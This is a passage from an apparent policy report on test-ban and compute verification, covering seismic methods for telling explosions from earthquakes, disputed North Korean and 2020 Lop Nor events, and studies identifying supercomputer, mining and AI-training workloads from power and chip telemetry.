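High frequencies fade with distance for all events, so fewer recordings rise above the noise. In the Nevada data, the separation between explosions and earthquakes kept improving up to at least 12 Hz, but the number of usable events fell sharply. One workaround is to divide the amplitude of high-frequency P waves by that of lower-frequency S waves, which are easier to measure. This worked well at China's Lop Nor site, but when Walter and colleagues tried it on Nevada data, a number of explosions did not separate from the earthquakes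 at all. Explosions in weak, porous rock lose strength at high frequencies, which lowers the numerator and cancels the effect the method relies on.

### Why explosions produce S waves at all

Real explosions produce plenty of S waves, contrary to the simplest theory. According to Pyle and Walter, seismologists do not broadly agree on the main cause.

One explanation for the S waves from an explosion is scattering, in which P waves and short-period surface waves run into irregular rock near the source and some of their energy turns into S waves. Another is spall, in which the explosion lifts the layers of ground above it, which then fall and hit the ground beneath. The impact produces surface waves that can scatter into S waves. The explosion may also make S waves directly, as it cracks the surrounding rock and the pieces slide against each other.

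Pyle and Walter tested these ideas using 22 chemical explosions in Nevada, with 44 kg to about 51 tonnes of explosive. The shots were fired in granite or in dry, loose sediment, at depths from the surface to 385 metres. If spall or rock damage were a major source of S waves, the surface shots should have looked different from the deeply buried ones. On average they looked much the same, particularly above 4 to 6 Hz, and all the groups separated well from earthquakes. Pyle and Walter conclude that rock damage probably isn't a major source of these waves, which makes scattering a more likely source. They add that the shots were small and released little of the stress already in the rock, so damage may matter more in large explosions.

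Rock type made some difference. Beyond about 150 km and above 8 Hz, the largest explosion in granite had consistently higher P/S ratios than the largest one in loose sediment, so an explosion in weak rock is somewhat harder to identify.

The chemical shots also had ratios similar to those of past nuclear tests nearby, including a small one of magnitude 2.2. This similarity helps researchers, who can't set off nuclear explosions to calibrate seismometers.

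Tectonic release distorted the surface waves of India's May 1998 test, but it seems to distort the P/S ratio less. Walter and colleagues found that high-frequency P/S ratios separated the Indian test from nearby earthquakes about as well as they did North Korea's 2006 test, which showed very little tectonic release, although they had few regional recordings.

### Nevada and Mount St. Helens

Nevada is a good place to test regional methods because the same area has had hundreds of well-documented nuclear explosions and many earthquakes. Taylor (1995), in *A Review of Broadband Regional Discrimination Studies of NTS Explosions*, describes a study of 233 of these explosions and 130 western US earthquakes. Four stations recorded the events, which had magnitudes from about 2.5 to 6.5. The researchers tried twelve discriminants. Comparing Pg with Lg gave disappointing results, as explosions and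 earthquakes overlapped a lot. Individual discriminants misclassified up to 40 percent of events at a single station and up to 25 percent when averaged over the network.

Combining the discriminants made classification much more accurate. Single stations still misclassified between 4 and 26 percent of the earthquakes, but the four stations together missed no more than 2 percent of the explosions. The explosions all came from one test site, and Taylor warns that explosions from more varied places might have been harder to classify.

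A later study used higher frequencies on 130 Nevada nuclear explosions, a large chemical explosion and 50 earthquakes, most of them on the test site. Pg/Lg separated explosions from earthquakes much better at 6–8 Hz. Combining it with Pn/Lg and a measure of how Lg's strength varied with frequency identified every explosion and misclassified only two earthquakes, both unusually shallow. Taylor reports this as a false-alarm rate of 6 percent, which implies that only about 33 of the 50 earthquakes had all the necessary measurements.

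Very small explosions may be too weak to measure even at regional distance, so researchers have tried the method at local distance, within about 200 km, with erratic results. In Pyle and Walter's data, the average P/S ratio for explosions was high very close to the source, dropped to the level of earthquakes by about 25 to 30 km, and rose again at around 80 to 100 km. Ratios from individual stations varied by a factor of ten. Small irregularities in the crust probably cause much of this variation, and current path models are too coarse to remove it.

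*Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes near Mount St. Helens* reports how far a dense network can make up for the scatter. Researchers compared 23 borehole explosions, with local magnitudes (a scale for nearby events) of 0.9 to 2.3, with 406 earthquakes of local magnitude 1 to 3.3. Up to 95 seismographs recorded each event, mostly from less than 120 km away. The best frequency band for telling them apart was about 10 to 18 Hz, well above the usual range for regional work.

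When the researchers took the median ratio from 16 or more stations, the detection rate was at least 98 percent and the false-alarm rate at most 6.3 percent. Performance was worse with fewer stations, especially with four or fewer. These results are impressive for such small events, but a false-alarm rate of 6.3 percent would still mean mistaking about 25 of the 406 earthquakes for explosions. The sample of 23 explosions is also small enough that a method that missed one explosion in ten would have about a 9 percent chance of catching them all.

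### Mine blasts and the European Arctic

A mine blast is an explosion but may not look like one in seismic records. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Versus P/S Amplitude Ratios in Low-Yield Seismic Event Discrimination*, Rathnayaka, Maguire and colleagues (2025) tried to separate earthquakes, mine blasts and other events caused by mining at the Kiruna iron mine in northern Sweden, two types at a time. The P/S ratio was less than 90 percent accurate for every pair.

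The way miners blast may be part of the reason. Harris, Ringdal and colleagues (2004) visited Kiruna and describe the method in *Ground Truth Collection for Mining Explosions in Northern Fennoscandia and Russia*. Miners drill fans of 7 to 12 holes upward into the ore and load up to 500 kg of explosive into each hole. The holes in one fan go off in sequence over about 1.5 seconds, and a single blast can include fans as much as 3 km apart, so the source is much more spread out in space and time than a single bomb.

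Harris and colleagues had P/S data from mines on Russia's Kola Peninsula, where underground miners also blast ore down from above. Both small and large underground shots had lower ratios than large open-pit blasts, particularly between 4 and 8 Hz. They had expected the small underground shots to behave most like a single buried explosion and to have the highest ratios. They suspect the falling ore produces much of the S energy. It's plausible that the same happens at Kiruna, but as of 2004 they had not yet compared the Swedish mines.

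A mine can also cause the opposite error, when a collapse is mistaken for an explosion. In the first Nevada study, one magnitude 3.5 event in Utah was consistently classified as an explosion at the four stations. It had weak Lg for its Pg and no Love waves. Its Ms was also low for its mb, so the mb:Ms test would have misclassified it too. Taylor contacted engineers at a nearby coal mine, who remembered a major collapse there on that day in May 1981. He thinks the event would probably have remained unexplained without their help.

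Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and colleagues (2000), in *Research in Regional Seismic Monitoring*, urged "great caution" in using P/S ratios in the European Arctic, which includes Russia's former test site on Novaya Zemlya. The area around the site has few earthquakes for calibrating the ratios, but analysts also have fewer events to check. Apart from confirmed nuclear tests, Ringdal and colleagues counted less than one event a year above mb 3.5 around Novaya Zemlya and in neighbouring western Russia. They recommended that the treaty's data centre not screen out any event above that magnitude in these areas, so that analysts would review each one.

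In *Seismic Event Discrimination Using Two-Dimensional Grids of Regional P/S Spectral Ratios*, Fisk, Taylor and colleagues (2009) got better results by widening the frequency band. They used 22 explosions and 37 earthquakes recorded at a single station at Kevo in northern Finland.

| Pn/Sn measurement | Explosions classified correctly | Earthquakes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 Hz | 68% | 51% |
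| 6–8 Hz | 82% | 84% |
| Pn at 2.5–9 Hz, Sn at 4–9 Hz | 96% | 97% |
| Same wide bands, with a map of path effects | 100% | 95% |

The remaining events in the first three rows were undetermined rather than misclassified. The last row uses a stricter statistical threshold, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others. The wide band helped because the strength of an explosion's waves can rise and fall sharply with frequency, so a narrow band may land on a peak or a dip.

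Ringdal's caution still seems sensible for small events. The Kevo station recorded only six nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, all between mb 5.5 and 5.8. Fisk and colleagues had recordings of 11 other events near the site, all mb 3.5 or smaller. Nobody has a Kevo recording of a small nuclear test at the site to compare them with.

### Machine-learned discriminators

A newer approach is to train a neural network on recordings that analysts have labelled, so that it learns the differences between explosions and earthquakes from the data. Many of these networks take as input a spectrogram, which is a picture of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. A spectrogram contains the information in the P/S ratio and much else.

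In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination in the Pacific Northwest*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) sorted about 200,000 recordings from more than 70,000 events into earthquakes, explosions, surface events such as rockfalls and avalanches, and noise. The best neural network was over 92 percent accurate on recordings from the same region, compared with 89 percent for the best of the older methods, which use features that researchers choose in advance. The explosions were mostly quarry blasts and similar events. The labels came from analysts, who had made some mistakes, so the accuracy partly measures how well the network agrees with the analysts.

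A different network in the same study did best on outside data, again with over 92 percent accuracy. That data consisted of surface events from around the world and blasts recorded at close range, so the result is only weak evidence that the network could separate ordinary earthquakes from explosions in a new country.

Rathnayaka and colleagues ran a more direct test. A network trained on Kiruna data reached at least 90 percent accuracy for each pair of event types, which the P/S ratio had not. A network trained on American earthquakes and explosions fell below 90 percent when they applied it to earthquakes and blasts at Kiruna. The study doesn't establish why. The network may have learned features of American geology that don't hold in Sweden, or it may have done worse because the explosions it was trained on were single shots near the surface, while the Kiruna blasts were sequences of shots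 800 to 900 metres down.

Srivastava (2026) also notes that purely data-driven networks struggle outside the regions they were trained on, and the conference abstract *Effective U.S. Event Classification Through Model Ensembling* describes this as typical. One remedy is to retrain a network with examples from the new region. *Deep learning and transfer learning of earthquake and quarry blast discrimination* describes a network trained in southern California and retrained on a much smaller set of recordings from eastern Kentucky. The retrained network reached 97.35 percent accuracy at single stations and 99.46 percent when the researchers averaged over all the stations, and it did better than one trained on Kentucky data alone. Retraining requires labelled explosions from the new region, and a country that has never tested a nuclear weapon can supply only quarry blasts and other chemical shots.

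Another remedy is to give the network features based on physics. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with two branches. One takes the recording as input, and the other takes high-frequency P/S ratios and the difference between two kinds of magnitude. This network did better in new regions than networks without the physics-based branch.

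Barama (2025), in *Global and Regional Explosion Discrimination*, also adds physical features, in this case to models trained on nuclear tests. Countries tested repeatedly at the same few sites, so a model could score well just by learning what waves from those sites look like. Barama therefore keeps all the recordings from a given source location together, in either the training set or the test set.

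## Disputed events in North Korea and at Lop Nor

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests, conducted between 2006 and 2017, and nobody seriously disputes what they were. According to Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here’s how we’d know*, the tremors and the radioactive isotopes they released quickly revealed them. Disputes arise over much smaller events, which only a few stations detect and whose signals are weak.

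### The explosion and collapse of 3 September 2017

The last and largest North Korean test took place under Mount Mantap at 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017. The treaty's data centre put its magnitude at about mb 6.1 and the US Geological Survey at 6.3. About eight and a half minutes later, stations recorded a second event of about magnitude 4.1 from the same area. That is roughly the size of North Korea's 2006 test, so the second event could in principle have been another bomb. It could also have been an earthquake that the first explosion set off, or a collapse of the rock above the cavity.

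Seismologists can separate these three possibilities with a moment tensor, which describes a source as a combination of volume change and shear. It is a three-by-three table of numbers, each giving the strength of a pair of opposing forces. The three numbers on the diagonal describe forces that push apart or pull together along three perpendicular directions, and the rest describe shearing. The table is symmetric, so only six numbers are independent. If the analyst rotates the axes to the right orientation, the shearing terms become zero and only the three diagonal numbers, m₁, m₂ and m₃, remain to describe the source.

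An explosion pushes outward equally in all directions, so its three numbers are equal and positive. Slip on a fault pushes outward along one axis and pulls inward equally hard along another, with no change in volume. A simple model of a collapse is a horizontal crack that closes as its roof drops onto its floor. All three numbers are then negative, and for ordinary rock the vertical one is three times as large as each of the others.

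The average of the three numbers, v = (m₁ + m₂ + m₃)/3, measures the volume change. Let r be the largest difference, ignoring sign, between v and any of the three. A common way to express the share of volume change is

k = v / (|v| + r)

| Source | m₁, m₂, m₃ (third is vertical for the crack) | v | r | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal explosion | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Fault slip | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
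| Closing horizontal crack | −1, −1, −3 | −1.67 | 1.33 | −0.56 |

To estimate a moment tensor, seismologists use a model of the Earth to calculate the ground motion g₁(t) to g₆(t) that each of the six independent numbers would produce at a station. The predicted recording is

u(t) = M₁g₁(t) + M₂g₂(t) + … + M₆g₆(t)

A computer then looks for the six values of M that best fit the recordings from all the stations together. This is more informative than a single ratio, but it needs good recordings from several directions and a decent model of the rock in between. When the source is shallow, an explosion's outward push and a source that expands sideways while shrinking vertically produce almost the same long-period surface waves. The first movement of the P waves at distant stations helps tell them apart, because it is a push for the explosion and a pull for the other source.

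Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *North Korea's 2017 Test and its Nontectonic Aftershock*, found that the second event radiated waves like those from a horizontal crack closing. They think the most likely cause was the collapse of cracked rock above the cavity, though they couldn't rule out other kinds of compaction. Satellite radar broadly supports this. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, measured up to 3.5 metres of outward horizontal movement at the surface and about half a metre of sinking. They attributed the sinking to an underground collapse and the later settling of damaged rock.

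### The event of 12 May 2010

The 2010 dispute began when four air-sampling stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon and its decay products in May. The air had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. Lars-Erik De Geer argued in 2012 that the measurements fitted a small nuclear test on about 11 May, although no one had reported a seismic signal from one.

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, searched recordings made at station MDJ in northeastern China on five days in 2010 that featured in De Geer's scenarios. They used cross-correlation, in which a computer slides the recording of a known event along a new recording to find where the two match. This method can find signals too weak for an ordinary detector. They did not find the signals expected from De Geer's scenarios.

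Zhang and Wen (2015) then reported finding an explosion, in *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010 in North Korea*. They too matched new recordings against those of known tests, using regional stations in China, and found an event of about magnitude 1.5 near the test site. They judged from its P/S ratios that it was an explosion and estimated a yield of roughly 3 tons of TNT, which is tiny for a nuclear test. Kim, Richards and colleagues (2017) re-examined the event in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They agreed that a seismic event had occurred but found that its P/S ratios were more like those of an earthquake.

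Both groups used the same kind of discriminant on the same event and reached opposite answers. The event's small size probably explains much of the disagreement. An event of magnitude 1.5 moves the ground about 400 times less than one of magnitude 4.1, so noise makes up much more of the measurement in both the P and S windows. A different choice of stations or frequency band can then change the P/S ratio considerably.

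The comparison events are also a problem because North Korea's announced tests were all more than two magnitude units larger than the disputed event. The correction for size therefore has to cover a wide range, and the area has few small earthquakes to check it against. The later study seems safer to rely on, since a small earthquake needs no special explanation. But an earthquake doesn't account for the xenon, and the lack of a recognisable explosion in the seismic record doesn't show where the gas came from.

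### The allegation about 22 June 2020

China carried out its nuclear tests at Lop Nor, in its Xinjiang region, until 1996. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament meeting in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. His speech is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He also accused China of "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", and of hiding its tests by decoupling, or setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. He did not give the test's time of day or magnitude, or name a station that had recorded it.

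*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. Earlier US reports had raised concerns about activity at Lop Nor but had not reached that conclusion.

Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, replied the same day in the CTBTO (2026) statement. He said that the monitoring network had detected no event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the network could detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

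China relied heavily on that statement. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said it fully demonstrated that the accusation was "completely groundless", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He accused Washington of inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests. The statement doesn't prove the accusation groundless, because a network that can reliably recognise only explosions above 500 tonnes can't rule out one of 100 tonnes.

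The Hudson Institute's transcript *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026) records the details the Americans gave on 17 February. Yeaw gave the time as 09:18 GMT and the magnitude as 2.75, as recorded at station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan. He said there was very little possibility that it was anything other than a single explosion. He thought the signal fit neither an earthquake nor the rapid series of blasts that miners use. When a reporter asked about the yield, he said it was impossible to tell from the reading. He also had nothing to add on whether China had ever carried out a test in the hundreds of tons or had only prepared for one.

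In a second CTBTO (2026) statement the same day, Floyd, who now had an exact time to check, confirmed that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". He said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so their cause could not be assessed with confidence from this data alone.

The two CTBTO statements are compatible, because the first was about events that look like nuclear explosions and the second was about events of any kind. Floyd also changed how he described the network's limits. On 6 February he said it could detect nuclear explosions of 500 tonnes or more, and on 17 February he said it could *identify* events consistent with such explosions. The second description is more accurate, since the network had detected something much smaller.

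### How weak the signal was

For an explosion in hard rock with no cavity around it, seismologists often use the formula mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ W, where W is the yield in thousands of tonnes. This gives an mb of about 4.2 for a 500-tonne explosion, the smallest that the network is said to be able to identify. If Yeaw's 2.75 is comparable with mb, the signal was about 1.5 units lower, so the ground moved about 30 times less.

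Detecting an event requires much less data than identifying it. A P wave has to stand out from the noise, and an array of sensors at a single station can help pick it out. Identifying the event by its P/S ratio also requires a usable measurement of the S waves, which are the weaker part of an explosion's signal. If the S waves are lost in the noise, the analyst knows only that the ratio is above some minimum. As events get smaller, surface waves are lost even before S waves, and a moment tensor needs clear recordings from several directions.

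The same formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes for magnitude 2.75. American officials seem to have reached a similar estimate. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* attributes to Yeaw an estimate of 10 tons for a nuclear explosion, or 5 tons of conventional explosive. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), also gives 10 tons as the State Department's figure.

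If the explosion was decoupled, its true yield would be larger than the seismic estimate. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report in which the strongest recorded reduction in seismic signal is a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the expected reduction in other rock is a factor of 20 to 40. China's known tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other hard rock. SWP multiplies 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons. Using the 5 tonnes from the standard formula would give 100 to 200 tonnes.

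SWP then argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because permitted experiments with conventional explosives are smaller. This is close to circular, because the yield is only that high if China decoupled the explosion, and the main reason to think it did is the belief that this was a concealed nuclear test. Without decoupling, a few tons of conventional explosive would be enough to produce the signal. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, makes this point in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026). He adds that nothing published about the signal is unique to explosions or, if it was an explosion, to nuclear ones.

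Yeaw went further than the seismic evidence allows when he said it was pretty obvious from the seismic graphs that the test had involved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Seismic waves can't even show that an explosion was nuclear. The United States may have other evidence, such as intercepted messages or air samples, but officials haven't said so.

### What independent seismologists concluded

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found the 09:18 signal independently. Liang quotes its press release of 19 February, which describes P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, which can be consistent with an explosion. But NORSAR could not locate the event precisely, and it cautioned that earthquakes can produce a similar pattern when only one good station has recorded them. It could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Ben Dando, its head of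 seismology and verification, told NPR that a natural event remained possible (Connecticut Public, 2026).

Having only one station makes misclassification much more likely. Suppose, as in the invented P/S example given earlier, that earthquakes average 0 on the corrected logarithmic scale, explosions average 0.45, and a single station's error is typically 0.3. An analyst who draws the line halfway between the two averages would mistake about 23 percent of earthquakes for explosions. With sixteen independent stations, the figure would be about 0.1 percent. The real numbers for Makanchi may be better or worse, but a P/S ratio from one station is suggestive evidence at best.

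The second event makes the ratio even harder to interpret. At 600 km, the fastest S waves arrive almost a minute after the fastest P waves. Signals from two events 12 seconds apart therefore overlap, and an analyst may measure a mixture of the two. The seismologist Steven Gibbons raised a related issue on 25 February in a thread that the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quoted. Someone had published a comparison that lined up the alleged explosion with earlier earthquakes. Gibbons pointed out another signal, from a similar direction, about 10 seconds before the one treated as the first P wave in that comparison. He had not yet published a conclusion.

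SWP interprets the two signals as a sign of decoupling, in which an explosion in a cavity was followed by the cavity's collapse. This is possible, and the 2017 test shows that collapses can follow explosions. But the coordinates in the CTBTO's second statement are about 59 km apart. If they are roughly right, the second event wasn't a collapse at the site of the first. Such weak events are difficult to locate, though, so the coordinates may well be wrong by tens of kilometres, in which case they aren't evidence for or against a collapse. SWP also rules out an earthquake, but NORSAR and the CTBTO do not.

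Other searches have not helped much. The CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images. It mentioned a magnitude 4.1 event that day, about 200 km from the test site, but this event came 80 minutes after the disputed one. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) gives its magnitude as mb 3.87, taken from the treaty data centre's bulletin, which listed no other event in the region for 22 June.

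Kitov suspected that the bulletin had missed smaller events, since its list for the wider region appears to be complete only above about mb 4.0. He knew only the date, so he searched three days of recordings by cross-correlation, using 76 known events as templates. The software produced 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 UTC, compared with about 11 if they had been spread evenly over the day. He takes the timing as a hint that most were mining or other industrial activity. No analyst has reviewed the candidates, and Kitov doesn't single out one at 09:18. Still, his results suggest that small industrial blasts are fairly common in the region at about that time of day.

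A larger event in the same area, on 27 February 2022, was much easier to identify. Stations recorded it at mb 4.8, close to the Lop Nor test site. It was about two magnitude units larger than the 2020 event, so the ground moved about 100 times as much. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared its waves with those of past nuclear tests and earthquakes there, and found them more like those of the earthquakes.

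More recordings of the 2020 event probably exist. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, most of it closed to outsiders. Paul Richards, who worked on the 2010 event, told *Science* that Chinese seismologists surely have data that could settle the matter and suggested encouraging China to share it. In August 2026 SWP still described the evidence as inconclusive and reported that Beijing had not responded to calls for more transparency.

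## Recognising scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining

Computer scientists can run the same program fifty times and measure it each time, whereas nobody can repeat the Lop Nor event of 2020 to get a better recording. They started doing this because supercomputer centres wanted to save electricity, schedule jobs well and catch misuse. *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) cites a 2014 case in which researchers mined cryptocurrency on a supercomputer belonging to the US National Science Foundation. Most of this early work assumes that users don't try to disguise what they run, so its results are a best case for anyone verifying a treaty.

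### What each kind of work asks of the hardware

Cryptocurrency miners compete to solve a puzzle by guessing. The mining program combines a batch of transactions with a guessed number and puts them through a hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable string of fixed length. If the result doesn't meet a target, the program changes the number and tries again. Each guess is independent of the others, so the chips exchange almost no data and can repeat the same short calculation for hours at a steady load. Bitcoin's hash function mostly occupies the processor, while Monero's relies heavily on memory.

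A scientific simulation usually works in steps. In a weather model, for example, each processor handles one block of the atmosphere. It calculates how that block changes over a short interval, swaps the values along the edges with its neighbours and starts the next interval. Power drops while processors wait for data, so the load can rise and fall regularly, as it does in AI training. The processors often exchange fairly little data. A cube with 100 cells on each side contains a million cells, but only about 59,000 are on the surface. Simulations also have longer phases for reading input and writing results. Some scientific programs split into independent calculations, and their load is nearly flat.

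The power used by inference depends on when requests arrive. Power jumps during prefill and falls during decode, but thousands of users send requests at different moments, so these jumps largely average out across a data centre. The total still rises and falls slowly over the day as people wake up, work and go to bed. This daily pattern also disappears if the operator has a long queue of stored requests that can keep the chips busy all night, such as millions of documents to summarise.

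### Identifying supercomputer jobs from power

An early study, *Power Signatures of High-Performance Computing Workloads* (Nazor, Hsu and colleagues, 2014), used 255 power recordings of 13 workloads on four kinds of hardware and found that a short list of statistics could capture a program's power behaviour. A signature for a whole recording can't identify a new combination of familiar programs, so *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* (Granados, Probst and colleagues) proposed splitting the recording into phases and matching each one separately.

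In experiments between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert used a single sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 computers to record the current 120 times a second. They ran 12 scientific benchmark programs 50 times each, but two finished too quickly to score. For the other ten, they divided each recording into two-second windows, calculated 24 features, and gave groups of four windows to a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree sorts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions and then votes on the answer.

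The results below include precision, which is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct.

| Program | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, GTC and MINIFE (equation solving, plasma physics, finite elements) | 100% | 100% |
| BT (fluid dynamics) | 94% | 97% |
| SP (fluid dynamics) | 94% | 84% |
| LU (fluid dynamics) | 89% | 100% |
| MG (multigrid solver) | 100% | 55% |
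| EP (independent calculations) | 51% | 76% |
| CG (conjugate gradient solver) | 50% | 3% |
| IS (sorting whole numbers) | 17% | 100% |

The three programs in the top row drew much more current than the rest and were easy to identify. EP and CG had fairly flat, similar loads, and the classifier often confused them. It recognised every case of the sorting program but also gave that label to parts of most other programs, so the label was wrong about five times in six.

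A rack often runs several jobs at once, so Copos and Peisert also added recordings of other programs to the recording of the one they wanted to identify. With ten others added, precision and detection for MINIFE were still about 93 percent, but lighter programs were much harder to identify. All the tests used new runs of known programs. The method was meant to expose unexpected work such as mining, but the experiments included no mining software.

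Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, repeated the idea on one IBM server, measuring power at the wall socket 200 times a second. They used six benchmarks, with four runs of each to build and tune the classifier and two to test it. Their accuracy measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

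The average F1 over the six programs was 98 percent when the settings stayed the same. It was about 84 percent in a second experiment, which used a different version of the programs and varied the number of parallel processes. Accuracy improved when the researchers gave each program a separate label for each number of processes, which suggests that the classifier was recognising the settings as well as the program.

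### A year of jobs on Summit

Benchmarks are tidier than the jobs people run. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) used a year of jobs from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The researchers had no labels for what the jobs were doing, so they used software to group about 200,000 jobs by the shape of their power use. They then dropped groups that were too small or too mixed, which left about 60,000 jobs in 119 groups.

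They then built a neural network to assign jobs to these groups, training it on 80 percent of the jobs and testing it on the other 20 percent. Accuracy was 93 percent with 17 groups and 86 percent with all 119. But the groups are based only on power patterns, so jobs with very different purposes can share one. For example, most aerodynamics and machine-learning jobs fell into the same broad category of heavy computing at high power.

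Karimi and colleagues also tested the network on jobs from later in the year. The table shows how often it chose the right group for jobs from groups it already covered.

| Data used to build the classifier | Following week | Following month | Following three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 months | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 months | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 months | 87% | 92% | 49% |

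The 49 percent comes from only one test period, because a single year of data allows only one test that long. Still, the decline over three months appears in every row. A separate version of the classifier could label a job "unknown", and it did so correctly for 82 to 91 percent of jobs with unfamiliar patterns. An "unknown" is more useful to a verifier than a wrong answer, although someone then has to investigate the job.

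### Telling neural networks apart by chip telemetry

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released telemetry, the readings a chip reports about itself, from 3,430 labelled jobs. Many jobs used several chips, so the dataset contains more than 17,000 separate recordings. Each covers seven quantities, including power, temperature, utilisation and memory use. The task was to use about 60 seconds of data to identify which of 26 neural networks was running.

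The best classifier, a random forest, was 93 percent accurate on data from the middle of a job. With data from the first minute, the best result was about 83 percent, possibly because different jobs load and prepare their data in similar ways. These figures may be too high. Chips working on the same job produce similar recordings, which would make the test too easy if recordings from one job were in both the test set and the data used to build the classifier. Barama avoided a similar problem with nuclear tests by keeping all recordings from one location in the same set.

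*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites this work as evidence that machine learning is distinguishable from other computing, but the challenge didn't test that, because all 26 classes were neural networks in training. The results do show that training runs differ enough for a classifier to tell many of them apart, so a classifier built on a few networks may struggle with a new one.

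### Covert mining

Criminals often install mining software on other people's computers, so that the victims pay for the electricity. A busy processor is weak evidence of mining, because games and video editing also keep it busy. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) uses hardware performance counters (the "HPC" in the title, not high-performance computing), which are built into the processor. They record low-level events, such as how often the processor needs data that isn't in its fast local memory. A mining program repeats the same operations so many times that some kinds of event become much more common than others.

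The researchers compared software for mining 11 cryptocurrencies with 11 ordinary tasks, including video calls, a game, 3D rendering and a molecular simulation. They recorded each program 50 times on ordinary laptop processors, tracking 28 kinds of event for 30 seconds each time, which gave 1,100 samples. They built the classifier with 90 percent of the samples, tested it on the rest, and reported near-perfect classification with only five seconds of data.

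The test set had only 55 samples of ordinary tasks, all from programs that were also in the other 90 percent of the data. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 5 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of getting all 55 right. Gangwal and colleagues also argue that the method can adapt to new currencies because many currencies share a few mining algorithms. This is plausible for a new currency that uses an existing algorithm, but a new algorithm would be a harder test.

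They assume that a covert miner wants to earn as much as possible and so won't slow the program down to hide it. That seems reasonable for most criminals but much less so for a government, which might accept a large loss of speed to hide a training run.

A sensor outside the computer can also detect mining. A chip's changing electric current produces a changing magnetic field, so a nearby sensor can follow the chip's activity without any software on the computer. MagTracer (Xiao et al., 2023) uses this method to detect mining on graphics chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites MagTracer as an example of using physical signals for defence.

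### Mixed workloads on AI chips

Some newer research is still mainly about managing electricity. *Minos* (2026) groups workloads by how often and by how much a chip's power exceeds its rated limit. As in the Summit study, the groups reflect power use rather than the workloads' purpose.

WAVE, a 2026 system by Xu and colleagues, measures a chip's activity in much more detail. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, it uses 24 performance counters and identifies families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. The measurements add 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes. This might be acceptable for an occasional check, but not for continuous monitoring of a business that serves customers. Telling kinds of inference apart is also a different task from telling inference from training.

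*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* instead uses nine readings that the chip reports anyway, taken once a second. Its undisguised workloads were much more varied than those of the MIT challenge:

| Type of work | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering or video processing | 36 |
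| Idle chip | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

In the baseline test, before the researchers turned to disguised training, the classifier only had to tell training from other workloads. It was 98.2 percent accurate on runs held back for testing, with a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.1 percent.

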